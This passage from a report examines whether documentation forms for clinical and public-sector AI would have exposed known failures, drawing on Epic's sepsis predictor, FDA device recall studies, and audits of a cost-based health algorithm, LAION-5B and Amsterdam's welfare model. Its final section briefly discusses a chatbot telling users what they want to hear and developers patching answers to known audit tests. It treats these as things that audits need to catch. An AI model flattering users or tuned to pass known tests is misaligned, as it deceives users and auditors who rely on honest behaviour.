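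A more innocent explanation for some of the decline is that hospitals have less data about a patient early on. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell between the last two stages, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Scarce data may therefore account for much of the drop in Epic's model, with its reliance on clinicians' actions making the drop worse.

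### What changed in the second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the company replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard that Epic said had not existed when it developed the first version. Hospitals can also adjust the new model using their own patients' records.

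Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and a later study supports those figures. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091 patient encounters, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90.

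When the threshold for Epic's sepsis predictor was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The required threshold ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not yet available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that period and had no reliable score beforehand.

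A second evaluation shows that even the improved model's accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing how sepsis was defined and when the predictions were made. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians its predictions. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis they used. Under Sepsis-3, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

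Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis predictor in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second.

Harris Health in Houston turned on the first version in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan study. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined its performance there during 2023. The model gave an alert in the six hours before sepsis in only 14.7% of cases. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Criticism of the model had already appeared in a leading medical journal and in the press when Harris Health turned it on, so a better information sheet might not have changed the hospital's decision either.

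### Fields that could have revealed the problem

The table shows how many guidelines request each field relevant to the sepsis model's flaws, and how many of Epic's 12 briefs contained it. The counts come from Lu and colleagues. Some fields did not apply to every brief.

| Field | Guidelines requesting it (of 15) | Briefs containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether validation was internal or external | 11 | 12 of 12 |
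| Definition of the outcome | 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Description of an external validation | 9 | 4 of 12 |
| How people labelled the outcomes, and their expertise | 7 | 3 of 11 |
| Whether the people judging outcomes knew the model's inputs | 7 | 0 of 9 |
| Coefficients or most influential inputs | 7 | 1 of 12 |
| Warnings on when to stop using the model | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 10% |

The sepsis brief, like the other 11, defined the outcome. If the definition mentioned billing codes and clinicians' interventions, a sepsis specialist could have seen the problem without running a test. Epic also says that hospital administrators could inspect the full formula and its inputs, which would have shown that antibiotics were among them. A purchasing manager could have read the same information and noticed nothing odd. Epic had filled in the fields, so the failure at this point was the reader's.

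Lu and colleagues published their reviewers' grades for each item, but copyright prevented them from publishing the passages behind the grades, so outsiders cannot check how the sepsis brief worded its definition. Published accounts of the original definition also differ, a disagreement that a public document would have settled. Singh described billing codes, while Ostermayer and colleagues wrote that Epic had used lactic acid values to classify patients.

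The field on whether validation was internal or external is useful even when the answer is "internal." A hospital then knows that nobody has shown the model to work elsewhere and can run its own test, as Michigan did. The separate description of an external validation would have been more informative, but eight of the 12 briefs lacked one.

The sepsis model used clinicians' orders as inputs, and clinicians' actions also helped determine when sepsis had begun, so the inputs and the outcome were never independent. It would have been hard to answer honestly whether the people judging the outcome knew the model's inputs without noticing this flaw. That question applied to nine briefs, and none included an answer.

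A warning on when to stop using the model could have helped hospitals after installation. Epic could have advised customers to reconsider the model if, say, most alerts arrived after doctors had ordered antibiotics. Houston's records for 2023 would have been enough to check such a rule.

### A short form with twelve items

A regulator who wants a short form might reasonably keep only the items that at least 10 of the 15 guidelines request. That would leave 12 items, about 5% of the original 220.

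| Item kept | Briefs that already contained it |
|---|---|
| Description of the dataset | 100% |
| Definition of the outcome | 100% |
| Setting of the training data and of intended use | 100% |
| Data cleaning and preparation | 100% |
| Whether validation was internal or external | 100% |
| Method of internal validation | 100% |
| Performance measures | 100% |
| AUROC | 100% |
| How clinicians should use the model | 100% |
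| Parameters used to train and select the model | 58% |
| Handling of missing data | 50% |
| Margins of uncertainty | 0% |

On this form, Epic's average completion rate would rise from 39% to 84% only because the form omits fields that Epic had left blank. In the invented example at the start, a shorter form exposed more failures because developers filled in more of the remaining fields. That could hardly happen here, since nine of the 12 fields were already full.

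Epic has since worked on the other three. After discussing an early version of the study with Lu and colleagues, it updated briefs with margins of uncertainty, its method of handling missing data and more detail on how it trained its models. These improvements show that a vendor will sometimes fill gaps when someone points them out, but a hospital could not have learned from them that the sepsis model relied on doctors' own suspicions.

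The short form, which cuts 95% of the items, would still have given an expert two clues to the failure that occurred: the definition of the outcome and the type of validation. But it would have given readers fewer chances to notice the problem, because it omits the description of an external validation, the labelling of outcomes and the model's main inputs. A reader who missed the significance of billing codes might have recognised it from seeing antibiotics in a list of inputs.

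The 12-item form also drops fields that matter for other failures, including results by subgroup. Ostermayer and colleagues noted that their patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and probably differed from those whose records Epic had used to build the model, and they suspected that this affected its accuracy. Wong and colleagues later checked the second version by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major disparities beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group. A hospital would need subgroup results to tell which of these situations it was in.

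Model cards and MINIMAR also include none of the list's 19 monitoring items, while the ML Test Score includes 17. Most of the other guidelines cover research papers, whose models may never be put into use. An item that few guidelines include can therefore still be important to a hospital that runs a model every day. Lu and colleagues similarly say that the most common items tend to concern performance and are not always the most important for deciding whether to use a model.

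The cut-off also affects which items the form includes. Nine guidelines request a description of external validation, one short of the number needed. Eight request results by subgroup and an explanation of how the model is updated. Lowering the cut-off to seven would add these items, along with how outcomes were labelled, whether the people judging outcomes knew the inputs, and the coefficients or main inputs.

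A regulator could instead keep the 12 popular items and add six others: a description of any external validation, the labelling of outcomes, the main inputs, results by subgroup, monitoring, and warnings on when to stop using the model. The form would then have 18 items, about 8% of the full list, and would cover the sepsis model's known flaws much better. The additions would take a disproportionate amount of work, because an external validation requires another hospital's data. But a developer that has not done one can write "none" in a few seconds, and that is still important for the reader to know.

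These six items are easier to choose now that the failure is known. Still, if a form's designers had asked doctors in 2018 how a sepsis alert could look accurate but be useless, some would probably have said that it might arrive after the patient had already been given antibiotics.

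## Missing clinical studies and recalls of AI medical devices

The sepsis predictor was one model, and hospitals learned which documentation fields mattered only after testing it. Researchers can compare hundreds of AI medical devices in the United States because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the devices it clears and a database of recalls. If manufacturers recall devices more often when the summary mentions no clinical study, that omission could have warned buyers.

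### What a public summary contains

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list in August 2024. Ninety-seven percent had reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer does not have to show that patients do better. FDA's *Content of a 510(k)* page mentions sections of 50 pages or more in the full submission, but the public usually gets only a summary.

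The federal rule on eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* page requires the summary to identify the manufacturer, the device and its intended use, and the older device it resembles, and to compare the two devices' technology. If the FDA's decision also relied on performance data, the summary must briefly discuss any clinical tests "submitted, referenced, or relied on".

A manufacturer can therefore leave out a clinical study without breaking any rule. It may never have done one because laboratory tests were enough to show equivalence, or it may have done one and not submitted it. Some software hardly needs one, such as a tool that only generates a work list for a radiologist. Under a related rule on eCFR, a manufacturer can also replace the summary with a statement promising to supply the information on request.

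Windecker and colleagues found a reported clinical study for 56% of the devices. For 24%, the manufacturer stated that no study had been done, and for the other 20% it did not say whether there had been one. More than half of the 505 reported studies had no stated design, and most of the others were retrospective, meaning that the developer ran the device on existing images or records. Only 12 were randomised trials. Results by sex were available for 29% of the studies (16% of all the devices), and results by age for 23% (13% of all the devices).

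Reporting on newer devices was still incomplete. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 gave patients' race or ethnicity.

A "reported clinical study" is also a weak standard of evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device cleared by December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, and only three of those trials measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. They add that missing public evidence does not prove weak oversight, since the FDA also monitors devices out of public view.

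### More recalls among devices without reported validation

A recall is a manufacturer's removal or correction of a product that breaks the laws the FDA enforces, as Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Manufacturers nearly always start recalls themselves. They may repair a recalled device and leave it in the hospital.

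In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recall events (a recall covering three devices counts as three events). About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This suggests that many of the faults were present at launch, when a test might have found them.

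Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for medical specialty, clearance period and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. Because recalls are rare, these devices were nearly three times as likely to be recalled as devices with reported validation.

The last of these had an even stronger association with recalls. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. They made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues also give the share without clinical validation for each type of company:

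| Manufacturer | Share without validation | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Established public company | 77.7% | 80 of 103 |
| Smaller public company | 96.9% | 62 of 64 |

Lee and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of recalled devices, but they look like shares of recall events. No fraction of 60 or fewer devices rounds to 77.7%, while the inferred counts in the right-hand column reproduce all three percentages and add up to 182.

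The difference matters because one device can have many recalls. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) list one with 27. The 64 events at smaller public companies could therefore come from a few products.

Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the smaller public companies' other devices lacked validation, so the 96.9% figure for recalls is hard to interpret. If 95% of those other devices also lacked validation, 96.9% would be unremarkable.

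### Why the gap shrinks after adjustment

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The raw recall rates differed by a factor of about three. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the risk of recall within a year for a typical radiology device that combines hardware and software and has no reported problems.

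| Clinical study | Devices recalled | Modelled one-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 13 of 505 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| Explicitly none | 17 of 218 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Not stated | 13 of 180 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

The model estimated that, at any given time after clearance, a device whose summary did not mention whether there had been a study was 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as an otherwise similar device with a reported study (hazard ratio 1.39).

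Hardware probably explains part of the drop from three to 1.39. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. In a hypothetical example where clinical studies make no difference, recall rates could be 12% with hardware and 2% without. If half of the devices without a reported study contained hardware, but only a tenth of those with a study did, the two groups' recall rates would be 7% and 3%. That difference would account for most of the raw gap.

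Those shares are invented, because Ren and colleagues do not report how many devices of each kind had a study. They are still plausible, since they imply about 250 devices with hardware, close to the actual 239.

The method also reduced the estimate. Because there were more than 30 possible factors and only 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues used a model that assumes most factors matter little, which pulls weak associations towards a ratio of 1. This makes false alarms less likely but can shrink a real effect.

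The model also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after sale, which could make 1.39 too low. If an untested device gives wrong readings, doctors complain, and the manufacturer recalls it, the complaints are part of how the lack of testing led to the recall. Adjusting for them removes some of the effect of not testing from the estimate.

The ratio of 1.39 has a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true recall rate is between 16% lower and about three and a half times as high. The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the result does not establish a link. It does not rule one out either, because most of the interval lies above 1.

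Ren and colleagues describe a factor as raising the risk if there is at least an 80% probability that its ratio is above 1. Missing information met this standard, but an interval that excluded 1 would have required a probability of 97.5%. Devices with missing information therefore probably have more recalls, but the abstract's statement that they "had an increased likelihood of recall" sounds more certain than the estimate.

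Lee and colleagues' result has stronger statistical support, but they did not adjust for hardware. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware but not for the type of company. A study that adjusted for both might find a smaller association than either study did.

The evidence on subgroup results is even weaker. Among the 505 devices with a reported study, manufacturers recalled one of the 145 with results by sex (0.7%) and 12 of the 360 without them (3.3%). If recalls were unrelated to whether results were reported by sex, a split at least this favourable to the devices with those results would still occur about one time in 14. This estimate does not adjust for hardware.

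### Whether a clinical study would have found the faults

If clinical studies prevent recalls directly, they should be able to find the faults that led to the recalls. Lin and colleagues' review of 691 devices cleared by July 2023 allows a rough check. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of these devices, and the review gives an example of the reason for each. The right-hand column below is a judgement about what could have revealed the fault.

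| Reason for recall | Information most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| Low sensitivity, delaying diagnosis | Clinical study results |
| Unintended video frames leading to wrong estimates | Clinical study, or tests with flawed input |
| Images flipped or reversed | Software test reports |
| Another patient's scan opened during a comparison | Software test reports |
| Faulty chemical packs causing false negatives | Manufacturing checks, monitoring after sale |
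| Locking mechanism preventing a scan | Hardware tests |
| Poor documentation of quality procedures | Quality management records |

Only one of the 40 devices was recalled with low sensitivity as the stated reason, which is the clearest example of a problem that a clinical study measures. A study might also have caught the problems with a few others, such as a device that gave incorrect measurements. But finding a weak battery or a cracked probe handle would not have required a test of diagnostic accuracy.

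Lee and colleagues' figures are more encouraging for clinical studies. They classed 109 of the 182 recall events as diagnostic or measurement errors. But this category is broad, and could include diagnostic errors caused by a scan displayed the wrong way round rather than by any weakness in the AI's analysis.

Chen and colleagues looked at the causes manufacturers gave for 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design accounted for 42% and device design for 8%. In another 23%, the manufacturer was still investigating, so it could not yet have said which documentation field would have helped.

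A missing clinical study may therefore often mean that the manufacturer tested the product poorly in general. A company that skips the study may also have tested its software too little, and a software fault then causes the recall. A blank answer about clinical studies would still be a useful warning. But a short form that kept that question and dropped the software test reports would lose the direct evidence of poor software testing.

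### Faults that never become recalls

A recall requires someone to notice a fault, so the number of recalls depends partly on how closely people watch the devices. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 39% of the devices with at least one adverse event report, compared with 4% of the rest. Some of the devices with reports were surely worse than the rest, but others may just have had more users, or users more inclined to report problems.

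In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 adverse event reports to AI devices and found that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. They caution that the manufacturers of those devices may be unusually diligent about reporting. Nobody can calculate a device's failure rate from these reports without data on how often hospitals use it.

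Babic and colleagues also argue that the typical failures of AI do not fit the FDA's reporting categories, which are malfunctions, injuries and deaths. A model that works less well for one ethnic group, or that gets worse as a hospital's patients change, has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. Doctors may not notice the problem without a deliberate test, as happened with the sepsis predictor. Subgroup results and monitoring plans could reveal these failures, so recall data may understate the value of both fields.

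Software companies can also correct a fault through an update that they do not label as a recall, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. This may be one reason why recalls of software-only devices are so rare. It probably hides more AI faults than mechanical ones, since a software update cannot repair a broken part.

These gaps could bias the comparison in either direction. If manufacturers without clinical studies also monitor their products poorly, some of their faults never reach the database, and the true link between missing studies and recalls is stronger than the measured one. If a company that pays for a study also follows its patients closely afterwards, it may find and recall more faults, which makes tested devices look worse than they are. But if untested devices are more widely used, they will attract more complaints and look worse than they are.

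### What would show that the field helps detection

The missing field has some value as a warning even if nobody knows why it is associated with recalls. If a hospital in August 2024 had refused every device without a reported clinical study, it would have avoided 30 of the 43 recalled devices (70%). It would also have turned away 368 devices that had no recall and accepted the other 13 recalled devices. The missing field is therefore a crude reason to reject a device and would work better as a reason to ask the manufacturer a question.

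This calculation still does not show that the documentation field helped anyone detect a fault. The recall studies compare products, and a clinical study could make a product safer even if no outsider read about it. To show that the field itself helps, researchers would have to separate the effect of doing a study from the effect of disclosing it.

The FDA could try to separate the benefit of disclosing a clinical study from the benefit of running one, using files it already holds. Some manufacturers presumably submitted a study that their public summary barely mentions or leaves out. If buyers and doctors found faults sooner in devices with a visible study than in similar devices with a hidden one, disclosure would explain part of the benefit. If there were no difference, the benefit would come from the testing.

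FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example model card and an example 510(k) summary that contains one. If such cards become common, researchers could also compare how quickly users discover faults in devices cleared before and after the change. More recalls might then be good news, if manufacturers were correcting faults that would previously have gone unnoticed.

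But the draft is not binding, and careful companies would probably adopt the card first, so the comparison would have the same problem as the existing studies unless the FDA required the card from a fixed date. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included the final version on its secondary list, and Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the priorities for fiscal 2027.

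### Whether smaller firms' devices fail more

None of these studies records how many people a manufacturer employs, so they cannot show whether firms small enough to use the European simplified form make riskier devices. Lee and colleagues divide companies mainly by whether they are publicly traded, but a private company can be large, and a "smaller public company" could have well over 750 staff, the European limit.

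The limited evidence is mixed. Private companies made about 47% of the devices but had only 8% of the recall events. They had roughly three events for every 100 devices, compared with 33 for public companies. If most small developers are private, these figures favour them and make it hard to argue from recalls that small firms need heavier documentation than large ones.

But private companies also accounted for only about 1% of the recalled units, which suggests that many of their products have few users. A fault is less likely to be noticed in a device that only five hospitals use. Private companies may also sell more software without hardware, though Lee and colleagues do not report this.

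The smaller public companies look worse, since nearly all of their recall events involved devices without validation. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may push public companies to launch too early. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe similar pressure on health care AI start-ups, whose valuations depend far more on clearance than on evidence that patients benefit. If they are right, a small private developer has the same reason to skip a clinical study and may not yet have had enough customers for the consequences to show.

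The recall data give a moderate reason to keep the question about clinical studies on a simplified form, and no good reason to exempt small developers from it. The form would not have to require a study. Developers could choose from three answers: a study was done (with its design named), no study was done, or no study was needed (with a one-line explanation). This would avoid the ambiguity of the 180 summaries that did not say whether a study was done, and it would let readers distinguish a harmless work-list tool from an untested diagnostic one.

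At present, a buyer can learn something when a manufacturer reports no clinical study, because other manufacturers do report theirs. Removing the question from the form would take away this information as well as the answers. Careful developers would have no place to report a study, so buyers could not use the form to tell them apart from other developers.

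## Three audits and what exposed each failure

Recall records show which devices failed, but rarely how anyone noticed. Audits are more informative because auditors usually publish what they examined and how. Auditors here are anyone outside the development team who checks a system, including researchers and journalists. The three audits below concern an American health-care algorithm, a dataset of web images and a Dutch city's welfare-fraud model. They are well known because each involved a serious failure, so they don't show how often good documentation prevents one.

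### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. Places are limited, and software helps decide who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which turned a year of a patient's insurance claims into a risk score. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

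The auditors worked through the hospital and contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished. They had the scores, the underlying data and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They also knew what quantity the algorithm predicted.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The auditors then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

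The algorithm predicted medical costs rather than illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as transport, distrust and discrimination by doctors. A sick patient who rarely managed to see a specialist cost little, so the algorithm gave her a low score.

### Whether a field for the target variable would have been enough

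The target variable is the quantity a model learns to predict. Annex IV covers it under design choices, and a truthful entry for this algorithm would have been "total medical costs next year".

Specialists would have learned nothing new from that entry. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, judging their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that Black patients generate lower costs than equally ill white patients. Both facts needed to foresee the problem had been published, and the algorithm remained in wide use.

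Subgroup results could even have reassured a reader. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked the algorithm's cost predictions by race would have reported, correctly, that it worked about equally well for both groups. The auditors found the bias only when they compared the scores with how sick patients were. The algorithm also did not use race as an input, which a developer might have listed on a form as a safeguard.

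An entry on human oversight would have been no more helpful. Doctors reviewed the scores before enrolling anyone, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A more useful form would ask how the target differs from what users want to know, and for which groups the difference is largest. But this only works if the developer knows the answer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians may each have lacked the knowledge to see the problem. A developer might have written that costs closely track medical need, which is true on average.

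A number would be harder to get wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new versions of the algorithm on the same patients, changing only the target:

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk 3% |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

A reader without training in statistics can still ask why the first figure is about half the third. A small firm may also be able to make the comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients from this case, 3% of the available data, to test a method for spotting distorted targets, and concluded that this sample was enough to pick the least biased target. The firm would still need data on illness as well as costs.

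Knowing the target variable was probably not enough to expose the bias, but it was essential for fixing it. Without knowing the target, the auditors could only have guessed at the cause of the bias they found. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the target with a mixture of cost and health cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

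### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web. LAION, a non-profit organisation, released it in 2022 so that researchers outside large companies could train image models. Its developers were unpaid, and the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI funded the work. The developers also completed a datasheet with more than 50 questions, which shows that a small organisation can complete a long form.

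Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, published the datasheet with their paper. It was frank about some dangers and uninformative about others.

| Subject | LAION's answer | What a reader could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | The data include sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, and tags mark likely cases | Whether any of it was illegal |
| Errors and noise | Some images are near duplicates | How many harmful images the filters had missed |
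| Validation of the collection methods | Manual inspection, and statistics such as image size and caption length | Whether anyone had tested the filter for illegal images |
| Ethical review | A university said that none was required, and a conference's reviewers found no serious issues | Whether child protection experts had seen the data |
| Uses to avoid | Nobody should put a model into production using the dataset as it is | How LAION would prevent this |

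Elsewhere in the paper, Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that they had filtered out illegal content using CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They also warned that automated filters are far from perfect.

The Stanford Internet Observatory began checking the data in about September 2023. David Thiel, who led the work, described it in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). An outside party had reported suspicious material to the group after failing to get anyone to act. The group ran the reported links through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material, and found no matches.

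Checking the full dataset would have taken 37 years at PhotoDNA's default limit of about five images a second, so the group started with images that LAION had tagged as most likely to be unsafe. When it found matches, it searched for similar images and checked those too. It never downloaded or viewed the images itself. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally examine such material, confirmed the matches.

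*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images, along with new ones that outside organisations verified. Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected images, and Hendrix reported more than 1,000 verified ones. Thiel guessed that the true total might be two to five times what the group had found, partly because about 30% of the links it checked no longer worked.

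Even 3,226 images are only one in 1.8 million, so an auditor who inspected 10,000 images at random would have had about one chance in 180 of seeing any of them. Direct checks of the data exposed the failure, but those checks depended on a record that LAION had made for every image. A summary would not have been enough. The paper also stated that 3% of images were tagged as unsafe, but an auditor could not tell from that figure which ones they were.

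The datasheet might have exposed the weak filter before the audit. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION had relied on its own list of keywords, and that with a child safety organisation's help it could have removed every known abuse image during collection. In the datasheet, LAION had to explain how it had validated its methods, and it mentioned no test of the filter. An expert in child protection would probably have noticed, but the conference reviewers who read the paper evidently did not object. A specific question about whether LAION had compared the images with databases of known illegal material would have made the omission much clearer.

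LAION took the dataset offline after receiving an advance copy of the Stanford report, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Cleaning was awkward because the dataset's public history would have listed every deleted link, which anyone could have used to find the abuse images.

Models trained on the dataset stayed in circulation after the data was withdrawn. The paper that warned against production use also cited Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, as evidence of the dataset's value. Stability AI said it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Thiel said the first versions had still been trained on images tagged as unsafe. He wanted platforms to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Almost a year later, a case study published by Partnership on AI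 (2024) reported that such models were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark-web communities. LAION's warning was clear and prominent, but nothing required the people who trained and shared models to follow it.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

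Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a thorough process for designing and reviewing the city's model. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city assessed its effects on privacy and human rights, and its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte both approved it. But in March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and advocates asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

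Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on about a year of past applications. Staff then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
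| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. A form that asks for "a fairness metric" would let a developer choose the one that makes the model look fairest. If the form instead asked for four counts per group (people rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed and wrongly passed), it would be only slightly longer, and a reader could calculate every measure in the table.

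Amsterdam measured fairness by the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had warranted investigation and more weight to their Western counterparts. Most of the difference by nationality disappeared. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background.

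The city tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Some of the reversal could have been chance because there were so few applications, but the project's manager said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. In November 2023 the responsible official stopped the pilot.

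Subgroup results exposed the first bias. The city found the second through monitoring, when it repeated the same tests on live cases. A file completed just before the pilot would have contained favourable, honestly reported subgroup results, and readers would have had little reason to expect the reversal.

The journalists' audit overlapped with the pilot and continued after it. In early 2023 they asked for the city's records and quickly received documents and code. They then realised they could not verify the city's analysis without test data, which privacy law prevented the city from sharing. The city agreed to run the journalists' tests itself and send them the totals from before and after retraining, for eight ways of dividing applicants.

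These totals showed that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not tested. But the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

Smart Check also has a short public entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, and this entry is close to what a simplified form might look like. The page, titled *Researchworthiness*, marks the model as out of use and was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the pilot. It still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. It omits the pilot's results and the reason for stopping. Under "technical design", the city repeated its list of the model's advantages. Nearly every field has an answer, so the entry would score well on completeness, but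 a reader would conclude that Smart Check had worked.

### Access to the system and access to documents

One response to unreliable documents is to rely on them less and let auditors examine the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and used the system, including documents, code, training data and internal test results.

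Their first objection to black-box audits is that a model has far too many possible inputs to test. The auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor can prove that a failure exists, but no number of queries can prove that there are none.

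White-box access reduces these problems. An auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, instead of searching blindly. Brief retraining can also show whether a dangerous ability the developer suppressed is still there. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tell conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. Thousands of harmless conversations would be weak evidence that it does not, and finding no trace of the user's politics in its internal workings would be much stronger evidence.

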